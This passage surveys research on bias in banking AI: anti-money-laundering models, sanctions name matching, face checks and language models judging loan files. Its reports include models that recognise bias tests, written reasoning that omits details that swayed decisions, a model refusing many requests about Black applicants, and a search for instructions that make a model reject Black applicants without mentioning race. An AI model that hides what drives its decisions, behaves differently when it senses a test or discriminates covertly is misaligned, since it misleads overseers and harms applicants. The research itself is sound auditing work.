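Moving a sender to another country also changes the activity one would expect from the account. Write M(*a*) for the activity expected in country *a*, which the researchers predicted with a separate model. They could then change the country while holding activity at its American level, and after that change the activity as well:

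natural direct effect = E[Ŷ(*a*, M(US))] − E[Ŷ(US, M(US))]

natural indirect effect = E[Ŷ(*a*, M(*a*))] − E[Ŷ(*a*, M(US))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. For every 100 payments the XGBoost model flagged with all senders in the United States, it flagged 143 when only the country label changed to India, and 206 when the activity changed too. The direct effect for India is therefore 43%, the indirect effect 63% and the total 106%. Multerer and colleagues typically regard a direct effect as unfair unless it is negligible, and an indirect effect as possibly acceptable.

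They calculated these effects for the 21 countries other than the United States with more than 30,000 payments each:

| | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the original data | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| F1 with country and activity | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Flip rate | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Median direct effect | −1% | −14% | +9% |
| Range of direct effects | −53% to +43% | −79% to +590% | −14% to +46% |
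| Countries with a direct effect above 25% in either direction | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Median indirect effect | +51% | −14% | −15% |

These percentages are relative to very low flagging rates. With all senders set to the United States, XGBoost flagged about 0.25% of payments, GNN-GIN 0.09% and GNN-PNA 0.035%. The paper gives these rates without a unit, but they match its precision and recall figures only if read as percentages. GNN-PNA's largest direct effect, 46% for Belgium, amounts to fewer than two extra flags per 10,000 payments.

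GNN-GIN improved most with the added data, and its results also changed most with the country label. With most country labels it flagged fewer payments than with the United States label, but with the Saudi label it flagged almost seven times as many. In the simulated data, 0.45% of payments from Saudi accounts were laundering, compared with about 0.1% for most countries, and the model evidently learned this difference. Multerer and colleagues stress that the country names are only illustrative, so the result is not evidence about real Saudi customers.

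XGBoost depended on country through the sender's activity score. Changing only the country label made almost no difference for most countries, but the model flagged about 50% more payments when the test moved senders out of the United States. The simulated American accounts were the most active, so moving a sender abroad lowered its activity score, and XGBoost flagged less active senders more often.

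### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and fairness?

Multerer and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because GNN-GIN, the model that gained the most accuracy from the added data, was also the least fair by their measure. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GNN-PNA scored 0.56 without any information on country, well above the 0.42 that GNN-GIN reached with it. Someone choosing among these models could get both the highest accuracy and a low dependence on country from GNN-PNA, and would face the trade-off only if already committed to GNN-GIN.

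Even for GNN-GIN, it isn't clear that country produced the gain. The researchers added country and activity together and did not train a model on activity alone, so activity may account for most of the rise from 0.20 to 0.42. A pattern across three models, each with one score on the same dataset, could also easily be chance.

However, the graph models used payment data from all 30,000 banks, which no real bank has. The researchers consider XGBoost's modest performance a realistic baseline for a bank that has only its own data. If such a bank can't match GNN-PNA's accuracy using the payment network, it may be more tempted to rely on country and other customer data.

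The split into direct and indirect effects doesn't settle what is lawful either. A direct effect may be legal, since a bank has to run extra checks on transfers to countries on the European Commission's high-risk list, though none of the countries in the simulated data is on such a list. An indirect effect may be illegal, because a neutral measure such as account activity that burdens foreigners without sufficient justification is the standard form of disparate impact. A bank can use the method to find out which kind of effect it has to justify.

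The simulation also leaves out many of the problems in real banks. Its labels are correct because the simulator generated the laundering payments itself, whereas a bank's labels record whom its staff suspected. The study measures changes in flagging, not the false positive rate in each country, so it doesn't show whether innocent senders in one country faced more false alarms than those in another. For the graph models, the researchers had to change the country of a whole set of payments at once, and they left the links between accounts unchanged. In reality, someone who lived in another country would pay different people.

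### Fraud benchmarks

The Bank Account Fraud datasets are a common public test for fraud researchers. The task is to spot fraudulent applications in data derived from real online applications for bank accounts. The datasets come in six versions, with groups that differ by age, income or employment status. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which tests a fraud model on the datasets, describes the kind of unfairness built into each version.

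One version of the data shrinks the minority group from 20% of applicants to 10%, while fraud stays at 1.1% in both groups, to test what happens when a model has too little data on some people. Another makes the groups equal in size but sets the fraud rate at 0.4% in the majority and 1.9% in the minority. In a third, the groups have the same size and fraud rate, but the majority has two extra inputs that make its fraudsters easier to tell from its honest applicants.

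By Chouldechova's formula, a model tested on the version with unequal fraud rates wrongly flags honest people in the minority at 4.8 times the rate in the majority if it is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of fraudsters in each. A gap of this size on that version therefore comes from how the dataset was built. The datasets can show whether a method copes with a known problem, but not whether any bank has the problem.

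The choice of fairness measure matters just as much. *GFLC* (2025), a method for correcting faulty labels, uses the datasets with a measure called equal opportunity, which requires a model to have the same true positive rate for every group. In lending, where the positive outcome is usually a repaid loan, this protects good borrowers. In fraud detection the positive outcome is fraud, so the measure requires only that the model catch an equal share of the fraudsters in each group. A model could meet this requirement while wrongly flagging honest applicants in one group five times as often as in another. A stricter measure in the same work also requires equal false positive rates, so it covers honest people too.

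*Fair for a few* (2025) shows how a model can have no gap between groups and still be useless. Three standard models flagged nobody in its second dataset, which has 307,511 records, 8.07% of them labelled "fraud". The models worked only after the researchers balanced the numbers of fraudulent and honest cases in the data. The dataset's size and the percentage labelled "fraud" match those of a public set of loan applications in which the label marks trouble with repayment, so the test probably has little to do with fraud.

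None of these groups closely matches nationality, race or religion. Of the three characteristics in the Bank Account Fraud datasets, only age is on the Dutch list of protected characteristics. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) comes a little closer. It simulates online card payments, has software learn when to ask a customer for extra authentication, and compares customers by continent. Fraud rates differ between the simulated continents, and the researchers argue that a fairness measure for fraud has to allow for this. But continent is a very coarse stand-in for the differences that matter to a bank's customers, and a simulation can't show how large those differences are.

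### How name matching goes wrong

Sanctions screening relies far more on fixed formulas than on learned models. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) reports that the most common formula is the Levenshtein distance. This is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The bank sets a threshold, and any pair of names that scores above it raises an alert.

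Two pairs of names show why name matching works better for some people than for others. "Hansen" and "Jansen" are different surnames, but they differ by only one letter in six, which makes them 83% similar. "Muhammad" and "Mohammed" are spellings of the same name, but they differ by two letters in eight, which makes them 75% similar. At a threshold of 80%, the bank stops an innocent Mr Jansen because of a listed Mr Hansen, and lets a listed Muhammad through if he opens an account as Mohammed. Lowering the threshold to 75% would catch him, but would also flag many more people whose names merely look alike.

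Spellings vary most in names from other scripts. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) explains that Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowel sounds unwritten. Anyone writing an Arabic name in Latin letters has to choose the vowels, so clerks in Cairo, Paris and Ankara spell the same name differently. OpenSanctions, which merges the world's sanctions lists into one database, no longer assumes that a person has one correct written name.

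Some names also appear on the lists very often. *The Mohammad Bias*, a count by the screening-data company Castellum.ai, found about 18,500 individuals on the main sanctions lists in February 2023. Mohammad and its variants made up 4% of the names, and Ali more than 1.3%. An innocent customer called Mohammad would therefore share part of his name with about 740 listed people. But most of the listed names were Slavic after the wave of sanctions against Russia, so people of Russian or Ukrainian origin probably get many false matches too.

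Banks can reduce false matches by comparing more than names. Kim and Yang describe a scoring scheme, common in the Netherlands, that gives up to 70 points for the name and 15 each for an exact match on date and place of birth. Someone with a listed person's exact name but a different birth date and birthplace scores 70. Someone whose name is only 80% similar but who matches on both other items scores 56 + 15 + 15 = 86. A threshold between 70 and 86 clears the innocent namesake and still flags the second person. The scheme can't help when the bank knows only a name, as is usually true of the person at the other end of a payment.

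Even so, Kim and Yang put false alerts at more than 90% of all sanctions alerts. They also built a prototype that added language processing to the usual formula, for instance to tell personal names from company names. It found more sanctioned parties but also raised more false alerts. They accepted this because they consider a missed match far worse than a false one.

### What the Dutch central bank tested

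DNB's *Sanctions Act examinations* describes a 2022 examination of screening systems at 31 banks and payment firms. The institutions ran lists of names compiled by an outside firm through their own systems. Two-thirds did well enough. The rest missed too many sanctioned names and payments, and DNB told them to fix this.

Part of the problem was fuzzy matching, which lets a system recognise names that are similar but not identical. DNB found that several institutions had difficulty detecting names that the testers had altered. Some didn't know what similarity threshold their system used, so they couldn't know how it affected customers with Arabic names. Some didn't know that the supplier would change the threshold on request. Many trusted the supplier's software and never tested it themselves.

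DNB repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2025, according to its *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026). It examined 59 institutions, including 21 banks, and 15 of them are making repairs. Screening at banks and payment firms had clearly improved, and institutions were testing their systems more often.

DNB says it looked at efficiency as well as effectiveness, but its published findings concern names that systems missed. It hasn't published how many innocent people the systems flagged or what kinds of names those people had. These details matter because a bank can fix a system that misses altered names either by buying better matching software or by lowering the threshold, which flags more innocent people whose names resemble listed ones. DNB's publications don't show which of these the 15 institutions chose.

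### Language models as matchers

A language model may correctly treat Muhammad and Mohammed as the same name and Hansen and Jansen as different names, which a method that only counts differing letters can't do. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve tested this ability on company names and street addresses. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared four large language models with standard fuzzy matching on 2,756 pairs, using near-matches that another language model had written. On average, the models raised 92% fewer false alerts than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so the researchers propose using them only for doubtful cases.

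The test gives little evidence about bias because Allen and Hatfield left out personal names. They explain that the US list has many transliterations of personal names, which they did not set out to study. They also took the names they tested from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, such as France, Ireland and Australia, while the most common original languages on the US list are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

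*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used real watchlist entries. OpenSanctions staff had judged whether the two records in each of 755,540 pairs described the same person, company or other entity. One pair consists of two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, both called Khalid Mehmood, with different fathers and different identity numbers. The matcher that OpenSanctions had been using gave the pair a score of 0.98, indicating near certainty that they were the same man.

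This matcher is a logistic regression with 18 inputs, a simple learned model, although Smith and colleagues describe it as rule-based. It reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 99.0% for the best language model, GPT-4o. Most of the pairs were matches, so a program that declared every pair a match would have scored 87%. The gap was much larger on the pairs that were not matches, where the older matcher wrongly joined about 62% and GPT-4o about 4%. These were hard cases because software had already discarded the pairs that looked nothing alike. OpenSanctions had also deliberately set its matcher to join too many pairs.

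Language models, by contrast, tended to miss true matches when the two records used different scripts, and to treat birth dates one day apart as proof that the records belonged to different people.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the study closest to a bank's daily work. Huyut works at a Turkish bank but used only public data: 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these customers, 1,200 were people on the lists, with their names spelled in various ways. A fuzzy matcher raised the alerts. Three language models then did the job of the first analyst, who compares names and birth dates under a written policy and either clears the alert or passes it to an investigator.

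Without a first analyst, 135 innocent people out of every 1,000 customers would have gone to an investigator because of their names. A fixed rule that cleared everyone whose birth date conflicted with the list cut this to 24. The language models cut it to 17, 7 and fewer than 1.

But the models also cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people, whom the fixed rule always caught. All three models passed a safety test Huyut had announced in advance, which allowed a model to be at most two percentage points worse than the rule. He then found an error in the software that invented the customers, which had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list. The rule had cleared them, as the policy required, but the test counted this as a failure. Without those 21 customers, no model passed. Huyut advises letting a fixed rule compare the dates and using the model only to judge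 names, a combination he hasn't tested.

Identity checks, by contrast, harm innocent people when they miss a true match. If the name on a customer's bank record doesn't seem to match the name on her identity card, she can't open the account. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) describes this problem at Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform. Indian names may include a father's name, a village or a caste, and the same person can be "Shubham Kumar Singh" on one document and "Shubham K Singh" on another. On 50,000 real pairs of names, letter-counting was right 57.4% of the time and a specially trained language model 99.02%.

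Dream11 then stopped manually reviewing doubtful cases. The company estimates that the model wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of users, who have to go to customer service. With 250 million users, even half a percent would be more than a million people. Chourasia and colleagues say the system is meant to reduce bias by handling diverse names better than rules do, and the overall accuracy makes that plausible. They don't report accuracy by region, language or community, so the remaining mistakes may fall mostly on a few groups.

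### Errors by the origin of the name

Among these tests of screening, only Huyut's divides the errors by the type of name, and it does so only for listed people whom the system missed:

| How the listed person's name was written | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with an added language-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as on the list | 100% | 100% |
| Parts reordered or left out | 100% | 100% |
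| With typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in Turkish spelling | 90.5% | 96% |
| Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling | 69% | 74% |

Each row covers 200 invented customers. The fuzzy matcher missed almost a third of the listed people with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as *Abdurrahman* for *Abd al-Rahman*. These misses raised no alert, so no analyst or language model could correct them later. The gap is so wide that the small samples hardly matter. But Huyut generated the spellings by rule, and real customers' spellings may be easier or harder to match.

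The gap may well end up harming people with Arabic-origin names, even though it means the system flags fewer of them. A bank that learns of the gap has a strong reason to loosen its matching for these names, and more innocent people who have them would then match someone on the list. Huyut doesn't report false alerts by type of name, so we can't tell from his study how large this effect would be.

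Studies outside banking suggest that false matches are also very uneven. Researchers who linked American doctoral graduates to publication records, in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), started with pairs that had matching names and checked which were really the same person. For East Asian names, only about 6% were. French and Germanic names had much higher rates. Many people share the same few East Asian surnames, and short names leave little to tell them apart. (The researchers used software to guess ethnicity from the names, which adds some error of its own.)

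Software can also miss true matches for such names. *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023) compared record-matching programs and found that the models did this 44% to 75% more often for people in the Chinese group. The researchers think this happens because Chinese names are so similar that the models learn to treat tiny differences as important.

Language models can also fail to match names written in their original script. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 601 pairs of names that belonged to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with the questions in Marathi. The model recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. The model is now old, and the task was harder than comparing two spellings. Much of the drop came from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to correct than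 missing knowledge.

### Face and document checks

Software that compares a customer's selfie with her identity document can wrongly reject her or wrongly accept an impostor who holds the document. A stricter matching threshold rejects more genuine customers and accepts fewer impostors.

The best-known evidence on wrongful acceptances and rejections in face checks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. Rates of wrongful acceptance often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. They were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones, and were also higher for women, children and the elderly. Some Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs explain part of the difference.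 Rates of wrongful rejection varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

In account opening, the factor of 100 mostly describes how easily someone else could pass as a customer with dark skin, though people often cite it as if it described how often a face check turns such customers away. Easier impersonation is a real harm because it exposes some groups more to identity theft, but it is a different error from wrongly rejecting a customer who is trying to open an account. The algorithms of 2019 are also far behind those that banks can buy today, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

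The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, tested complete commercial products rather than algorithms alone in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024). It recruited 3,991 volunteers through community groups, social media and survey panels. The volunteers belonged to five racial and ethnic groups and rated their own skin on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. They went through five suppliers' identity checks, which compared a selfie with the photograph on a document.

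The products in the GSA study differed in how equally they treated groups. One wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine volunteers, give or take 4.5 points, and no group by age, sex, race or skin tone fell outside that margin. Another rejected Black volunteers and people with darker skin more often than others. A third worked better for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders than for everyone else. So a bank can buy a face check that treats groups about equally, but it can't assume that the one it buys does. The study leaves out the suppliers' names, so a bank can't use it to choose between them.

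The study probably understates the problem, for two reasons. It left out volunteers who gave up partway, some for technical reasons. A bank's app would lose these people as customers, and they may well be older or have cheaper phones. The groups were also fairly small. If the volunteers were spread evenly over the ten skin tones, each tone would have about 400 people, and at a rejection rate of 10.5% a gap of up to about four points between two tones could be due to chance. A gap that size would affect many people at a bank that opens a million accounts a year.

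None of these figures include the second document or the employee's review that may still get a rejected customer her account.

### From a test to a bank's live system

A laboratory test can show that software reacts to one factor, because the researcher can change that factor and hold everything else constant. Comparing real customers cannot isolate a factor as cleanly. Without knowing who launders money, a bank could use the same method by changing the country in its customers' records, rerunning its model and counting how many alerts appear or disappear.

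Accuracy figures from laboratory tests are much less likely to hold at a bank. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) trained a model on the earliest 6.65 million of 9.5 million simulated payments and tested it on the latest 1.43 million. About 89% of the model's alerts were correct, but it found only 64 laundering payments. At the dataset's usual rate of 0.1%, there would have been about 1,400. Nahimana and Gaba warn against reading such results as a forecast of real performance. Real data have gaps and late corrections, their labels are uncertain, and launderers change their behaviour when a bank gets better at catching them.

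OCBC's money-mule model also had 89% of its alerts confirmed, but this figure comes from live use. Zhang and colleagues chose the share of alerts confirmed as their main measure because it includes the analysts' decisions as well as the model's. Unlike a simulation, it can't show how many mules the system missed or whether the analysts were equally demanding with every customer.

A supplier may also test its matching software at one threshold while a bank unknowingly runs it at another, as DNB discovered. Huyut points out that a real bank has far more customers for each name on the sanctions lists than his test did, so his number of alerts per customer isn't representative. His programming error also reversed the main safety finding of a carefully planned study, and he noticed it only because a simple rule failed when it never should have.

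The missing evidence on name matching would be easy to collect. DNB has already had test names run through the live systems of 59 institutions. If it added a few thousand invented innocent customers with Arabic, Slavic, Chinese, Turkish and Dutch names and counted the alerts, it could calculate each institution's false positive rate for each kind of name.

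## Credit models: tests with altered applicants and studies of loan records

Researchers can measure bias in lending better than in money-laundering checks, because lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid, and because US law makes mortgage lenders report their decisions along with applicants' race. Some researchers write loan files that are identical except for a personal detail such as race or name, give them to a model and compare its answers. Others analyse records of real loans and refusals. Recent tests with altered files mostly examine large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The records mostly come from lenders that combined scorecards, automated underwriting software and loan officers.

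Lenders don't usually let language models decide on loans, but the models are becoming good enough for it. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge real applications to Home Credit, a consumer lender, without training it on repayment records. It ranked applicants by risk about as well as conventional models trained on a thousand past loans, and scoring all 307,511 applicants would cost about $15. The applications included each person's age and family situation.

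### The 2024 tests

In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2025).

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same file, and it proposed interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Writing "Black" in the file affected approvals about as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for weaker applications. A Black applicant with a credit score of 654 was 13.3 points less likely to be recommended for approval than a similar white applicant, and on an average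 loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

Hispanic applicants also did worse than white applicants, though the gap was smaller. Applicants aged 70 were approved 1.6 percentage points less often than those aged 30, and their interest rates were 17 basis points higher. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

A lender wouldn't normally tell its software an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap to 10 basis points. When they changed only the applicant's city, comparing places in the same state with large and small Black populations, the interest rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was too small to detect.

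All eight models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, proposed higher interest rates when the file described the applicant as Black. The racial gap in approvals varied more between models. Meta's Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus recommended approval 9.8 percentage points less often for Black applicants, and it answered only 74% of the requests about them, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants. A smaller Anthropic model had a much narrower gap, so more capable models were not necessarily fairer.

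When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. Reminding the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspected that instructions hide the problem without solving it. They tested five open models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers, and found that minority applicants were on average less likely to be approved or got worse terms. In their simplest test, they gave a Mistral model only a man's race and credit score. Among men with scores below 600, the model offered Black men higher interest rates than white men, yet it was more confident about approving Black men's loans. A test of approvals alone would have suggested that it favoured Black men.

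### Names and stated race on newer models

Most tests on newer models show no gap against Black applicants, and some show a small gap in their favour. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, gave 18 models the same loan file. The applicant wants to borrow $10,000, earns $50,000 a year, has a credit score of 680 and has missed no payments in five years. Chupilkin varied the applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education in all 32 combinations, and each model rated every combination ten times on a scale from 0 to 100.

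Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. Older applicants scored 0.41 points lower than young ones. Citizens of non-Western countries scored 0.61 points lower than Western citizens, although that difference could be due to chance. A university degree made the largest difference, 1.54 points. White men without degrees had the lowest average score, 75.9, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 78.8.

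Whether such differences matter depends on the bank's cut-off for approval. On these averages, a bank that approved every rating above 70 would accept all the groups, while one with a cut-off of 77 would accept some and reject others. Fourteen of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, but others, including Claude Sonnet 5, rated them lower. The test used only one loan file, so it doesn't show how the models treat applicants whose finances are much weaker or stronger.

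*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 invented credit files. The researchers signalled race and sex by adding 40 pairs of first names and surnames to the files. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, decided whether to approve the loan, and ranked applicants in groups of four. The researchers did the same for job applications and medical emergencies, which gave them 36 comparisons between groups. Chance alone would make one or two of these look significant, so they corrected for the number of tests, after which no gap was statistically significant.

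The models rated applicants with Black-sounding names very slightly higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction either. The ranking test was less sensitive and could not have detected a penalty of less than 0.13 places for loan applicants, so small penalties remain possible. Twelve files are also a weak basis for conclusions about lending in general.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, used many more files in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They made 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. Google's Gemma 3 12B, an open model, approved 27.27% of the white versions and 27.13% of the Black ones. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, and 12 of those favoured the white name. The margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 percentage points,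 so the test would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points Bowen and colleagues found with names. Two other open models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the names alike.

Other models favour women and minorities. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Their software lists personal details that might affect decisions, writes versions of each application with and without each detail, and counts the decisions that change. Five of the models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 6 points higher for applicants from ethnic minorities and 3.7 points higher for members of minority religions.

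The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned these details, because the method was designed to find influences that models leave out of their explanations. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. A bank employee who read only one explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

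Tests on job applications show the same change over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo from May 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 points, while no model from July 2024 or later significantly favoured them. Results for age and sex are less consistent. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models favour older and male loan applicants, whereas Chupilkin found the opposite for both age and sex.

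The gap against Black applicants has largely disappeared on newer models when the file states their race or gives a typically Black name. How much the models improved is uncertain, because none of the newer studies reused the loan files and questions of Bowen and colleagues. The models still recognise race, however. Tripathy and Buckmann found a signal inside Gemma 3 that separated the Black versions of the files from the white ones, and when they strengthened it, the model reversed almost all of the 32 approvals of white applicants they tested.

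Tripathy and Buckmann also had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma 3 refuse Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective one told Gemma to look for signs of social credibility, including in the applicant's name. Gemma then approved 37.6% of white applicants and 10% of Black ones. Two instructions that didn't refer to names produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points. A bank is unlikely to write the first instruction, but it could easily write something like the others, which asked for applicants who fit the profile of past reliable customers. It would need to test the model with its own instructions, since a model that does well with neutral ones may not do well with the bank's.

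### Neighbourhoods, scripts and writing style

Models that treat names alike may still react to other information about a person's background. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used 8,373 real applications from American neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They presented each application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The files contained no names, and the two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income, by at most 10%, and its percentage of minority residents.

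Four small open models judged the files, first without special instructions and then with various instructions against bias. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged over five states and three groups:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
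| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications that listed the real neighbourhood and 34.0% when a white neighbourhood was listed instead. Instructions worked far less reliably than they had for Bowen and colleagues. Asking Qwen for fair decisions that complied with the law widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

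The models also gave different reasons for refusing the two versions. Llama 3.1 cited inadequate collateral more often for the minority neighbourhood, although the ratio of the loan to the property's value was the same. Llama Open Finance cited the applicant's credit history more often, although the file contained none. Mistral refused both versions about equally often, but in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York it chose "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the white versions. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and applicants can't work out from "other" what to correct or dispute.

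These results have several limitations. Each file stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright, and US law forbids lenders from considering a neighbourhood's racial make-up, so the test is closer to stating the applicant's race than to using a subtle proxy such as a postcode. Real lenders had refused every application in the sample. The files also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers formatted their requests in a way the models had not been trained on, which could have weakened the instructions against bias.

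Even so, a bank that tested Llama 3.1 8B only with names would have missed a 12-point gap. Tripathy and Buckmann had found that the model treated Black and white names alike in mortgage applications, and in the hiring study it favoured Black names by 3 points.

Names can also influence decisions when they belong to people the applicant deals with. Mortgage lenders check applicants' bank statements, and *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI assistants that do this work. Its creators added a wire transfer to a statement and asked the assistants which transactions were foreign. Nothing but the sender's name differed between versions. The table shows how often (in %) three assistants classed transfers from individuals as foreign:

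| Sender's name | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Arabic, in Arabic script | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Arabic, in Latin letters | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese, in Chinese characters | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Chinese, in Latin letters | 100 | 70 | 0 |

American bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so the rows with Latin-letter names matter most. In those rows, GPT-5.5 treated individuals with English and non-English names alike, whereas Claude called almost every transfer from someone with a non-English name foreign. The gaps were wider for company names, and even GPT-5.5 called 60% of transfers from companies with Spanish names foreign. The test used only about ten names per language, but most of these gaps are too wide to be chance. If a borrower's brother Miguel sends him money for the deposit from within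 the United States, the borrower might have to explain a transfer wrongly labelled as foreign.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that writing style affected approvals. Three of their seven models approved applicants more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, if the application showed a good command of English. Two approved formally written applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Both preferences would put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, though neither is explicitly based on origin. Legally, this would be disparate impact unless the lender could show that writing style helps predict repayment.

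### Random answers and recognisable tests

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and researchers can mistake this variation for bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did so in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They divided the spread of scores across six groups of names by the difference between two runs with the same name. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias, but they proved that it would be about 2.25 without any bias, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average further apart than two random numbers. After the correction, the only differences with a consistent direction were in hiring, where white men scored lowest.

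*MASCA* (2025) describes a credit-assessment system made of several cooperating language models. When its developers changed the sex listed for applicants from male to female, the outcome changed in 14 of 115 files, which they took as a sign of bias. Accuracy fell from 65% to 58% with this change, and to 51% when they removed the applicants' sex. The developers attribute the larger drop to indirect bias from related inputs, but the system may be sensitive to any change in the file.

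Models can also detect when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sometimes showed the models four copies of one application under different names. The models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test for bias 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant gap. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as that of any name.

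Even a perfect test with altered files measures only how a model reacts to the detail that changed. Because everything else in the files is identical, the test cannot show how a lender's model affects real groups that differ in inputs such as length of credit history or home ownership. Researchers also need loan records to study those effects.

### Refusals in real loan records

In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. These figures alone don't show discrimination, because the groups differ in income, debt and credit history. Researchers have long debated how much of the gap these differences explain.

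*The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), by the American news organisation The Markup, analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019 and compared applicants who were alike on 17 factors, such as income and debt. Lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white ones. The figure was 70% for Native Americans, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latinos. Despite the title, the records couldn't show whether software or staff had made any particular decision.

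Trade associations for the lenders replied that the analysis left out credit scores, which lenders always consider. The objection was serious because credit scores affect refusals and average scores differ between groups. But the reporters couldn't have included the scores, because the government removes them from the public data to protect applicants' privacy.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage records that included the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems American lenders consult. These systems don't receive the applicant's race. They recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Once the researchers allowed for such factors, most of the difference in refusals disappeared, leaving a gap of 1 to 2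 percentage points. Part of that gap came from risks that lenders could see but the researchers couldn't.

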